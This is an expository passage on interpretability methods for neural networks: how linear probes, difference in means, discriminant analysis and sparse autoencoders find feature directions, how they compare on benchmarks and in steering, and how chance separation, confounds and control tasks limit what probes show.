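Wei and colleagues' theory of 2026 explains why the nonlinear step matters. An injective affine map can't change linear separability, so any improvement within such a layer must come from the activation function. To measure partial progress, they consider every half-space that contains all the activations of a target class A, and find the one with the fewest activations from the competing class B. Their score is

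s(A, B) = 1 − (number of B activations still inside) / (number of A activations)

The score is 1 when the classes are linearly separable. In the exclusive-or example, the line through the two points with the property leaves one of the other two points on each side. A half-space bounded by this line and including it therefore contains both points with the property and one without it, so the score is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. After the two ReLU neurons, the score is 1. The score isn't symmetric in general, because the half-space must contain every member of A but may also contain some members of B.

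For ReLU, GELU and the similar function SiLU, Wei and colleagues prove conditions under which the activation function excludes more competitors while keeping out those already excluded. They also show how to construct an affine layer that meets these conditions for suitable data. This guarantees an improvement before the classes are fully separable, when a test for perfect separation would not yet detect any.

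They then examined a small vision transformer trained on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes of images. At each of its 12 MLPs, they searched, for each class, for a hyperplane that separated it from all the others in the training set. In the fully trained network, they found one for 7 classes before the GELU step of the first MLP and for 177 after it. From the third MLP onwards, they found one for 177 classes both before and after the GELU. In the untrained network, they found one for no classes before the first GELU and for about 65 after it, which again shows how much separation a nonlinear step can produce without learning.

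The other 23 classes may also be separable, because the search can miss a hyperplane that exists. The experiment used a fixed set of training images, so it doesn't measure how well the same hyperplanes would work on new images. The theorems give sufficient but not necessary conditions for improving separability, and they don't yet cover attention or normalisation that depends on the input. They can explain how one MLP makes a class easier to separate, but not why separability rises through a whole transformer.

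## How the direction is found from data

Many directions separate two classes of activations when the classes are linearly separable, and many still do about equally well when the classes overlap. Researchers choose among them with an estimator, a rule that turns a sample of activations into a vector. Two estimators can return quite different vectors from the same sample, mainly because some are designed to find a good probe vector and others a good representation vector.

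### Difference in means

Difference in means needs only activations labelled by whether the input has the property. In the four-text example from the previous section, the texts with the property had the activations (3, 4) and (4, 1), which average (3.5, 2.5). The texts without it had (1, 1) and (0, 2), which average (0.5, 1.5). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (3, 1). This happens to be the direction with the widest margin too, although the calculation does not optimize for separating the groups.

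Suppose each activation is a fixed vector m, plus a second vector a if the property is present, plus some error. The least-squares estimate of a is the difference in means, which is the mean activation with the property minus the mean activation without it. Since a is what the property adds to the activation, the difference in means estimates a representation vector.

The estimate is correct only if nothing else differs between the two groups on average. Suppose the representation vector for happy is (0.6, 0.8), but the happy texts in the sample also have cat values 1 higher on average. The difference in means is then (0.6, 0.8) + (1, 0) = (1.6, 0.8), about 27 degrees away from the correct direction. A sample with the same average cat value in both groups would fix this, but collecting more texts of the same kind would not.

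### Logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis

Logistic regression fits a probe to the same labelled activations. It computes a reading r = w · f + c, converts it to a probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ), and adjusts w and c to minimise the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the labels. A reading of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a reading of 2 gives 88%. Since w is a probe vector, it depends on what else the layer represents.

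*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains why difference in means and logistic regression can find different vectors when two features' directions overlap, as those for cat and happy do. Suppose half the texts have a cat value of 1 and half have a cat value of 0, and happiness varies independently. The difference in means for cat is (1, 0), the correct representation vector. Logistic regression tilts away from the happy direction, towards the probe vector for cat used in earlier sections, (1, −0.75), because happiness does not affect the reading along that vector.

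If the training examples are linearly separable, logistic regression has no finite solution. Once w puts every example on the correct side, doubling w and c moves every predicted probability closer to 0 or 1 and lowers the loss, so the weights can grow without limit. Marks and Tegmark note that the direction of w then approaches the one with the widest margin. A linear support vector machine, one of the probes in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), is explicitly trained to find that direction.

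The usual remedy is a ridge penalty, which adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss to keep the weights finite. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tries several values of λ and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy on held-out examples. A very strong penalty turns logistic regression back into difference in means, because it holds the weights close to zero, where the loss falls fastest along the difference in means, as the proof of the equal-means theorem showed.

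Linear discriminant analysis has an explicit formula:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the two class means, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their own class mean. The formula gives the direction with the largest δ, the gap between the two classes' average readings, measured in standard deviations. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no other probe is more accurate on average than this one with the right threshold. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the same direction under these conditions, given unlimited data.

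In practice, data is limited. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the covariance matrix Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and an estimate of it from fewer examples than dimensions has no inverse. Difference in means uses only the two averages, so it is attractive when labelled examples are scarce.

### One dataset, two directions

A two-coordinate example shows how far the estimators can disagree. Suppose two classes are equally common and normally distributed, with means of (0, 0) for the class without the property and (1, 0) for the class with it. Within each class, both coordinates have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8.

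The difference in means is (1, 0), so projecting onto it gives the first coordinate. The two averages of that coordinate differ by 1 and its standard deviation is 1, so δ is 1 and the accuracy is Φ(0.5), or 69%.

For linear discriminant analysis,

Σ⁻¹(1, 0) = (1, −0.8) / 0.36 ≈ (2.78, −2.22)

which points in the direction (1, −0.8). The average readings along (1, −0.8) still differ by 1, but the variance falls to 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. The standard deviation is 0.6, δ is 1.67, and the accuracy is Φ(0.83), or 80%.

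The second coordinate has the same distribution in both classes, but like neuron B in the previous section, it helps by measuring variation that the two coordinates share. For the activation (1.2, 1), the first coordinate on its own suggests that the property is present, because it is above the halfway point of 0.5. But the second coordinate is 1 above its average, and with a correlation of 0.8, this accounts for 0.8 of the first coordinate's 1.2. The remaining 0.4 is below 0.5, so the better guess is that the property is absent.

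Adding the property moves an activation by (1, 0), but the most accurate way to detect that movement is to project the activation onto (1, −0.8). These two directions are 39 degrees apart, and more data would not bring them closer together, because each is correct for its own purpose.

A standard way to stabilise the estimate is to add a constant to both variances in Σ before inverting it. Adding 1 gives the direction (1, −0.4) and an accuracy of 76%. Larger constants bring the direction closer to the difference in means.

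### Weights do not show where the signal is

This problem also occurs in brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn against reading a classifier's weights as a map of the brain areas involved in a task. In one of their examples, only the first of two measurement channels differs between the conditions, yet the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

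In the simplest example, one channel records the signal plus the patient's heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the two weights are equally large. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) calls a variable like the second channel a suppressor and gives a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age, yet a good model might still use age because normal blood pressure changes with age and the model has to correct for that.

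Likewise, the size of a neuron's weight in a probe on a language model doesn't show whether the neuron responds to the property. The weights are set to read the feature, which includes canceling out other signals in the activations.

For linear models, Haufe and colleagues give a formula that converts a probe vector w into what they call an activation pattern:

a = Σₓw / (variance of the readings)

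Σₓ is the covariance matrix of all the activations, with both classes pooled. In the worked case, pooling raises the variance of the first coordinate to 1.25, because the class means differ there. Multiplying Σₓ by (1, −0.8) gives (1.25 − 0.64, 0.8 − 0.8) = (0.61, 0). Dividing by the variance of the readings, which is also 0.61, gives the pattern (1, 0), which equals the difference in means. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes the same cancellation for linear discriminant analysis in general, and *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives it for a best-possible classifier on two variables with correlated noise.

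The conversion is less reliable for a probe that is not the best one. If a probe reads only the first coordinate, with w = (1, 0), the formula gives (1.25, 0.8) / 1.25 = (1, 0.64). This pattern has a large entry for the second coordinate, although the probe ignores that coordinate and it doesn't differ between the classes. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) explains that the pattern depends on the weights only through the probe's predictions. The pattern therefore shows which coordinates vary with the predictions. Those coordinates are the ones that carry the property only if the probe has already removed the shared noise.

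### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, only a large number of activations. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, write its two steps as

z = σ(W_enc f + b_enc)

f̂ = W_decᵀ z + b_dec

The encoder takes the dot product of the activation f with each row of W_enc, adds a bias and applies a step σ that sets most of the results to zero. Ordinary ReLU does this for negative values, while TopK keeps only the k largest. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by the matching row of W_dec and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

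average of ‖f − f̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

although TopK versions can omit the second term. As explained earlier, the encoder rows serve as probe vectors and the decoder rows as representation vectors, so this estimator produces both.

With the encoder rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), the decoder rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and no biases, the activation (2.6, 0.8) gives the correct feature values, z = (2, 1). The decoder then returns 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8), which matches the activation exactly.

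But the objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few active entries, which doesn't always favour the correct features. Suppose cat and happy nearly always occur together, with cat twice as strong. A single entry whose decoder row points along (2.6, 0.8) could reconstruct these activations as well as separate entries for cat and happy. If decoder rows must have length 1, the single entry's value would be 2.72, while the two separate values would add up to 2 + 1 = 3. Training would favour the single entry because it has a smaller total value and fewer active entries. Mencattini and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting with orthogonal concept vectors, that an autoencoder limited in how many entries it may use can gain accuracy by merging concepts that often occur together.

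Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, show another way to lose a feature. In their example, three features have the values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the layer has only two dimensions and stores the last two features in opposite directions. The activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the autoencoder returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature shrinks to a fifth of its value and the third disappears. The layer is partly responsible, because true values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same activation. Cui and colleagues prove that their simplified autoencoder recovers every feature when features are so rare that two are almost never present at once.

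To find the direction for a particular property, someone then has to choose an entry from the autoencoder's dictionary, which may contain over a hundred thousand. They can use written descriptions of the entries or test the entries on labelled examples, in which case the method requires labels even though training the autoencoder does not.

### Which direction reads best

On simple material, the choice of supervised estimator makes little difference. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark wrote sets of short, unambiguous statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", then trained truth probes on some sets and tested them on the others in three LLaMA-2 models. Difference in means transferred worse than logistic regression in the 7-billion-parameter model but about as well in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified statements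 about Spanish vocabulary with more than 95% accuracy with either estimator.

The choice of statements also affected the result. Adding negated sentences about cities ("is not in") to the training set improved transfer, mostly to other negated sentences. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the negations counteract features such as a close association between two names, which goes with truth in ordinary sentences but with falsehood in negated ones. This applies the remedy for the cat and happy problem to real data.

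*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, found the same near-tie. It used GPT-4o-mini to write texts containing each of 500 concepts, and gave every estimator 144 labelled examples per concept. It tested the estimators on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, both for detecting the concepts and for steering the models towards them. Some test texts used a related word in the wrong sense.

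| Method | Detection (area under the ROC curve) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe trained on cross-entropy | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder entry, chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder entry, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts, without the model's activations | 0.914 | Not applicable |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |

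The detection scores for difference in means and the linear probe are statistically indistinguishable. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so most of these concepts were easy to recognise from vocabulary alone. The test may therefore have been too easy to reveal a difference between good estimators and very good ones.

Gao and colleagues found clearer differences between methods on human-written texts, including film reviews, sarcastic headlines, hate speech and factual claims. They trained probes on six datasets at every layer of six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Averaged over layers, their tuned logistic regression was 7.15 percentage points more accurate than difference in means and 3.52 points more accurate than logistic regression with a preset penalty. At the best layer, the gains were 3.96 and 3.08 points.

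Much of the advantage therefore comes from tuning the penalty. On the Common dataset, difference in means was more accurate at the best layer than untuned logistic regression in all six models. The results also depend on the measure. For difference in means, Gao and colleagues report accuracy with a threshold halfway between the class means, and a poorly placed threshold can lower accuracy. *AxBench* reports the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

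Sparse autoencoders could in principle help a probe by replacing thousands of raw coordinates with a short list of meaningful features. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page. They passed activations from Gemma-2-9B through autoencoders, kept the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes, and trained logistic regression on these. They compared this approach with five ordinary methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

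Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether practitioners benefit from having autoencoder probes available alongside the ordinary methods. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data, since picking the best autoencoder after seeing the test results would have overstated its performance. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, this procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance was slightly lower than with the ordinary methods alone.

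The researchers expected the autoencoders to do better under harder conditions, but found no meaningful average gain with as few as two training examples or with classes as uneven as 5% and 95%. They also compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression after corrupting up to half the labels, and again found no advantage. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, such as by being in another language, the autoencoder probes often transferred worse than logistic regression. These results are good evidence against using these autoencoders to build probes for properties that researchers can already label. They are weaker evidence about using autoencoders to discover properties that nobody thought to label, which is why autoencoders are trained without labels.

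### Which direction changes the output

The estimators differ more when researchers steer models with the resulting vectors. Marks and Tegmark prompted the LLaMA-2 models with two statements labelled true or false, followed by an unlabelled statement about a Spanish word. They added or subtracted a truth direction at a few positions in the last statement. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labels false statements true as confidently as true ones, or the reverse.

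When the directions came from the statements about cities, difference in means scored 0.77 and 0.90 for the two changes in the 13-billion-parameter model. Logistic regression scored only 0.13 and 0.19, although its probes classified the Spanish statements about as accurately. The gap was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, where difference in means scored 0.58 and 0.89 and logistic regression scored 0.55 and 0.99. Across four sets of training statements, two models and both changes, difference in means had the largest effect in 14 of 16 comparisons.

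Some of this gap may come from the length of the vectors. Marks and Tegmark scaled each probe's vector so that adding it changed the probe's output from its value for the average false statement to its value for the average true one. For logistic regression, the scaled vector is the difference in means projected onto the probe vector, which is shorter than the full difference unless the two point in the same direction. In the worked case with correlated noise, its length would be 0.78 instead of 1.

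Wu and colleagues largely avoided this problem by trying 14 steering strengths for each method and concept, choosing the best one on half the instructions and scoring it on the other half. A language model judged whether the steered answers contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Difference in means still scored 0.239 at steering, against 0.098 for the linear probe, although the two had tied at detection. This gap would be expected if difference in means estimates a representation vector and the linear probe estimates a probe vector. Choosing autoencoder entries with labelled examples also affected the two tasks differently, raising the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 without improving steering.

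Difference in means did better than sparse autoencoders, but all these scores were far below the 0.894 for asking the model in a prompt. Sparse autoencoders may also have done poorly because of how Wu and colleagues chose entries from them. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled the entries with a supervised procedure and report steering close to that of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that scored 0.615 in *AxBench*.

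Successful steering also doesn't identify the property that a direction represents. Marks and Tegmark made another direction from nonfactual text, using the difference between passages with a likely last token and passages with an unlikely one. It did poorly as a probe for truth, but the difference-in-means version scored 0.70 and 0.54 at changing the 13-billion-parameter model's true and false answers, higher than any logistic-regression direction in that model. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because true statements about Spanish words also tend to be probable ones.

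Gao and colleagues report a 100% success rate for steering, as measured by the probe itself. Their method calculates how much of the vector to add for the probe's probability to pass 99.99%, then adds that amount, so it would succeed with any probe. The amounts are more informative than the success rate. The typical addition had a length between about 4 and 12, depending on the task, but the largest was 249. They also had a language model judge 300 steered texts, and their vectors controlled sentiment better than those of one rival method, but this test did not compare them with difference in means.

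### Whether a second sample gives the same direction

Gao and colleagues tested how much the direction changes with the training sample. They randomly dropped 20% of the training texts, recomputed the direction, and repeated this 20 times for each layer. They then averaged the absolute cosines between the resulting directions. In a typical combination of model and dataset, the average over layers was 0.90 for their tuned logistic regression and 0.81 for the version with a preset penalty. Difference in means was more stable than either, as expected from an estimator that only takes averages.

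Any two of these runs shared about 80% of their texts, so probes from independent samples would agree less. In the mathematical model that Gao and colleagues use to explain their results, the cosine between two probes from independent samples is roughly the square of each probe's cosine with the true direction. If two such probes had a cosine of 0.64, each would have a cosine of about 0.8 with the true direction.

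A stable estimate can still be wrong. In the example with correlated noise, both estimators would converge with unlimited data, one to (1, 0) and the other to (1, −0.8). The difference in means for happy would also converge, to (1.6, 0.8), if every new sample had the same surplus of cats.

### Why two dictionaries differ

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features because training starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random seed that sets those weights. For one feedforward network in Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 entries had only 30% of their features in common. Features differed between seeds in several layers of three models. TopK autoencoders shared fewer features than ReLU autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty,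 even at the same level of sparsity.

Logistic regression with a ridge penalty has a single lowest point in its loss for a given dataset, so theолution doesn't depend on where training starts. An autoencoder's loss can have many low points of similar depth, so different starts can lead to different dictionaries. For example, a dictionary with separate entries for cat and happy rebuilds the activation (2.6, 0.8) perfectly, and so does a dictionary with one entry for both. If the layer represents more features than the dictionary has room for, training must also leave some out, and which ones it leaves out can depend on the start.

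The entries an autoencoder learns depend on its dictionary size as well as its random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and Al Moubayed (2025) moved entries from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some could replace an existing entry that behaved similarly. Others improved the reconstruction when added, so the smaller dictionary had been missing something. They also found that a larger dictionary is not simply a more complete list. When they trained another autoencoder on the decoder rows of a large one, many rows turned out to be combinations of features that resembled entries in a smaller dictionary. For example, an entry for happy texts about cats might break down into one for happiness and one for cats.

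Referring to "the" direction for a property therefore leaves out the data and method used to find it, which readers need to know. A difference in means depends on the pair of text collections compared. A logistic-regression direction also depends on the penalty, and an autoencoder direction on the dictionary's size, sparsity and random seed. Another autoencoder run may produce no matching direction. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

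A direction that reappears under several random seeds is a better candidate, since the random start can't explain it. But it may still mix two properties. If cats and happiness nearly always occur together in the training texts, every run may merge them into one direction.

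## When a separating direction says little about the model

A hyperplane that perfectly separates a model's activations on happy texts from its activations on other texts doesn't show that the model represents happiness or uses it to choose its words. A hyperplane can also separate texts with random labels, and a probe may detect some other property that happy texts share. Even if happiness can be read from the activations, it may be readable only as a by-product of other computations, and later layers may not use it. Researchers have to test each of these possibilities.

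### Separation by chance

In 1965, Thomas Cover published a formula for the probability that a hyperplane can separate n points in d dimensions when coin flips decide their labels. Kuchelmeister (2024), in *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes*, notes that several mathematicians proved equivalent results independently in the early 1960s. For a hyperplane that doesn't have to pass through the origin, the formula is

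P = [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d)] / 2ⁿ⁻¹

where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. It requires the points to be in general position, which means that no hyperplane passes through more than d of them.

With four points in a plane, the probability that a line can separate a random labelling is (1 + 3 + 3)/8 = 7/8, or 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are exclusive-or and its negation.

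When n is at most d + 1, the numerator includes every possible term and sums to 2ⁿ⁻¹, so the probability is 1. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a hyperplane can therefore separate up to 4,097 texts in general position, whatever their labels. With 8,000 texts, the probability is about 98%. It falls to exactly 50% at 8,194 texts and to about 1% at 8,400.

Chance separation is no rarer with real activations than the formula implies. Kuchelmeister describes later proofs that, under mild conditions, the formula gives the lowest probability for any distribution. Uneven classes can raise the probability further. Kuchelmeister also quotes an upper bound, which implies that chance separation is practically impossible in 4,096 dimensions if the rarer class is expected to have at least 12,291 examples (3 × 4,097). Most probing datasets are far smaller. *AxBench*, for example, provided 144 labelled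 examples per concept.

For six datasets and 28 layers, Gao and colleagues searched for a hyperplane that classified every training text correctly, and found one in 152 of 168 cases (90.5%). The count ranged from 22 of 28 layers for a dataset of factual claims to all 28 for sarcastic headlines. Some searches gave convergence warnings, so the researchers treat the result as a diagnostic, not as proof. For the Common dataset, they found a separating hyperplane at 24 of 28 layers, but their tuned probes correctly classified only 72% to 75% of new texts from that dataset, even at the best layer of each of six models.

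### Held-out data

The standard way to guard against chance is to test a probe on texts it was not trained on. If coin flips decide the labels, a probe can fit the training texts perfectly but will be right about half the time on new ones. High accuracy on new texts therefore shows that the probe found a real pattern, provided the new texts are independent of the training texts.

Randomly splitting a small dataset can create a pattern in the training set that is reversed in the test set. Sam Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, trained probes on 80% of 3,000 statements about cities and tested them on the rest. Some did much worse than 50%, which pure noise shouldn't cause. Marks traced this to the split. Suppose 100 statements are about India and half are true. If 44 of the 80 in the training set are true, only 6 of the 20 in the test set can be.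 A probe that learned to call statements about India true would then be right on just 30% of the test statements about India.

Gao and colleagues also repeated their test on CounterFact, a dataset of factual claims, after putting all claims about the same subject on the same side of the train-test split. Accuracy should have fallen if the probes had depended on recognising subjects from the training set, but average accuracy at the best layer rose slightly, from 84.3% to 85.8%. The India problem may again explain this, if many subjects appear in both a true and a false claim. The new split also cut their method's lead over a nonlinear method from 1.94 percentage points to 0.01.

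### Control tasks

Held-out texts usually contain many of the same words as the training texts, so a probe can do well on them by memorising a label for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe could achieve this way. Their probes predicted parts of speech from activations in ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying each word and memorising its label.

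They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes perform about equally well on the real task, but the large nonlinear one could learn almost any labels, and even the linear probe memorised a good deal. On another task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, a nonlinear probe was slightly more accurate on random labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%).

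Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were 97.2% accurate on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but their selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to identify words.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the control task gives each word only one label, unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, whereas the real task also requires context.

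Another objection is that accuracy on the control task depends partly on the model. Hewitt and Liang designed the task so that only the probe could learn the labels, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. A probe can only memorise a label for each word if the activations let it identify the word, so low selectivity may partly reflect how clearly the model stores word identity. A high score on random labels is still a good reason to distrust a probe's accuracy, but the exact difference between its scores on the real task and on random labels is harder to interpret.

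### Untrained networks

A probe can also pass both tests on an untrained network. Alain and Bengio's experiments with digit probes and Wei and colleagues' experiments with image classes, described earlier, showed how well random weights can separate classes.

In *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks*, Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026) prove a result that helps explain this. In a simple case, one class lies along the horizontal axis and the other along the vertical axis, with the origin left out. No line separates them, because each class extends in both directions from the origin. But if a layer squares both coordinates, the first class has a positive first coordinate and a zero second coordinate, and the second class has the reverse, so the direction (1, −1) separates them.

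Their theorem covers two classes that lie in separate r-dimensional subspaces, which meet only at the origin. With high probability, a layer with random weights followed by squaring makes them linearly separable, if its number of neurons is at least proportional to

(r³ / sin²θ) × log(r/δ)

where θ is the smallest angle between the subspaces and δ is the allowed probability of failure. For images whose classes have around ten dimensions each, they estimate a width on the order of 1,000 neurons, which is realistic for an actual network. Experiments with ReLU instead of squaring gave similar results.

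If a probe works as well on a randomly initialised copy of a network as on the trained one, its success is not evidence of anything learned in training. If it works only on the trained network, training made it work, though perhaps only by making some correlated property easier to detect.

### Probes that follow something else

A confounded probe detects a correlate of the property it is meant to detect. For example, in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Pythia-410M, a small language model, to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "The keys to the cabinet", the verb should be plural ("are") because the subject is "keys".

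The probe read the activation at the last token before the verb and was 93% accurate. But a classifier given only the identity of that token was 84.7% accurate, and always guessing the more common answer would have scored 66.9%. About two thirds of the probe's advantage over guessing could therefore have come from the token's identity alone.

This shortcut probably worked because every sentence in the dataset had one to four nouns between its subject and verb that were opposite in number to the subject. A classifier could learn that a singular noun just before the verb, such as "cabinet", means that the verb is plural. Testing the probe on phrases such as "The key to the cabinet" would expose the shortcut, because a probe that relied on it would predict "are", while one that read the subject's number would predict "is".

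Marks and Tegmark's negated sentences, described in the previous section, provide this kind of test of whether a probe detects truth. A probe that detects how closely two names are associated would do well on ordinary sentences and badly on negated ones, while a truth probe would do well on both.

Testing a probe on shifted data can reveal that it relies on a correlate only if the shift changes that correlate. For example, negating the sentences wouldn't reveal that a truth probe was detecting the formality of the text.

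### Exclusive-ors with no obvious use

Even a probe that detects exactly the intended property may be detecting a by-product. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, claimed that when a language model represents two features linearly, it also tends to make their exclusive-or linearly readable, even when the model has no obvious use for it. As the section on separability showed, the two features' directions alone do not make the exclusive-or linearly readable, so the network would have to compute something more.

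Marks found the claim implausible and tested it on LLaMA-2-13B, but the results supported Shah. Probes could read exclusive-ors of seemingly arbitrary features. For example, a probe could detect whether a text met exactly one of two conditions: containing "true" rather than "false", or containing "banana" rather than "shed".

One commenter suggested that the exclusive-or of two features can be readable because of interference, meaning that a network computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present. Suppose feature A adds (1, 0, 0) to the activation and feature B adds (0, 1, 0), but the two together produce (1, 1, −0.2) instead of (1, 1, 0). The readout (1, 1, 10) then computes exclusive-or, giving 0 when neither feature is present, 1 when only one is, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are. But the readout vector has a length of about 10, so the two classes are only about 0.1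 apart along it, and a small amount of noise would mix them up. The commenter therefore predicted that such exclusive-ors would be readable, but with a narrow gap between the classes.

Ordinary neurons can produce the same effect without training. Suppose two features each have the value 1 or −1, and a ReLU neuron has the weights (1, 0.4) and no bias. When the features have the same value, its output is 1.4 or 0, which averages 0.7. When they differ, its output is 0.6 or 0, which averages 0.3. Because the averages differ, the equal-means theorem implies that a linear predictor can learn something about the exclusive-or from this neuron. The same is true for any nonzero weights if the neuron has no bias.

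Others thought the exclusive-ors might be useful. An early layer's computation can't depend on which features later layers will use, so a network might benefit from computing many combinations and discarding most of them later. Shah pointed out that an exclusive-or with the presence of "not" could help a model process negation. Shah expected both explanations to be partly true, with usefulness accounting for the more prominent exclusive-ors and accident for the rest.

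The size of the effect is uncertain. One commenter tried a similar experiment on a different model and got above 90% accuracy on the individual features but at most 75% on their exclusive-or. A probe can reach 75% without detecting exclusive-or, because "at least one is present" gives the right answer in three of the four cases. In Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, others found exclusive-or accuracy above 75% only at the last layer, at one point in training.

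Marks and Shah also disagreed about what the result means for other probes. Suppose the model stores three values: truth t, geography g, and their product tg, which encodes the exclusive-or. Each of t and g is either 1 or −1. If every training text is about geography, g is always 1 and tg equals t, so a probe may weight t and tg equally and output t + tg. On texts about other subjects, g is −1 and tg equals −t, so the output is always 0 and the probe fails completely.

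Shah replied that basic features are usually more salient than derived ones, meaning that activations vary more along their directions. If the model stores the product as 0.2tg, the difference in means on the training texts is proportional to (1, 0.2) in the t and product coordinates, and the reading is t + 0.04tg. On texts about other subjects, the reading is 0.96t, which still has the correct sign.

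Shah saw the problem as an ordinary spurious correlation. Marks agreed that it could be described that way but thought it was much harder to fix, because nobody can collect training texts that vary every combination of features. A million features form about half a trillion pairs. Both thought the exclusive-or directions were probably not salient enough to cause much trouble in practice. Still, the finding weakens the argument that anything a linear probe can read must serve a purpose in the network.

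### Removing a direction

Researchers can test whether later layers use a feature by changing it inside the network and measuring the effect on the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed one such test in *Amnesic Probing* (2021). As Wang and colleagues describe it, the method uses a linear probe to find the directions that carry a property, removes them from the activations, and measures how much the model's performance changes. If the model depended on the property, it should now do worse. Elazar and colleagues applied the method to BERT and found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much removing that property harmed the model's word predictions.

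A drop in performance is hard to interpret because removing one feature can change others. The cat and happy features from earlier sections show how. The activation is (2.6, 0.8), and the probe vectors are (1, −0.75) for cat and (0, 1.25) for happy. The correct readings are 2 for cat and 1 for happy.

| Removed from the activation | Result | Cat reading | Happy reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2.6, 0.8) | 2 | 1 |
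| Its component along the cat probe vector | (1.32, 1.76) | 0 | 2.2 |
| Its component along the cat representation vector | (0, 0.8) | −0.6 | 1 |
| The cat representation vector times the cat reading | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 1 |

Removing the component along the probe vector makes the cat feature unreadable but more than doubles the happy reading. If the model's output then changed, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had been using cat. Only the last method removes cat cleanly, and it requires both of the feature's vectors.

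Correlated features make it hard to define successful removal. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) imagine a language with two verbs, "go", which appears only in the singular, and "walk", which appears only in the plural. The model stores grammatical number along one axis and the choice of verb along another. Removing the number axis is the right intervention, but the choice of verb still reveals the number. If 70% of verbs are singular, the remaining axis carries all 0.88 bits of information about number. A researcher who kept removing directions until no probe could recover the number would also erase the choice of verb.

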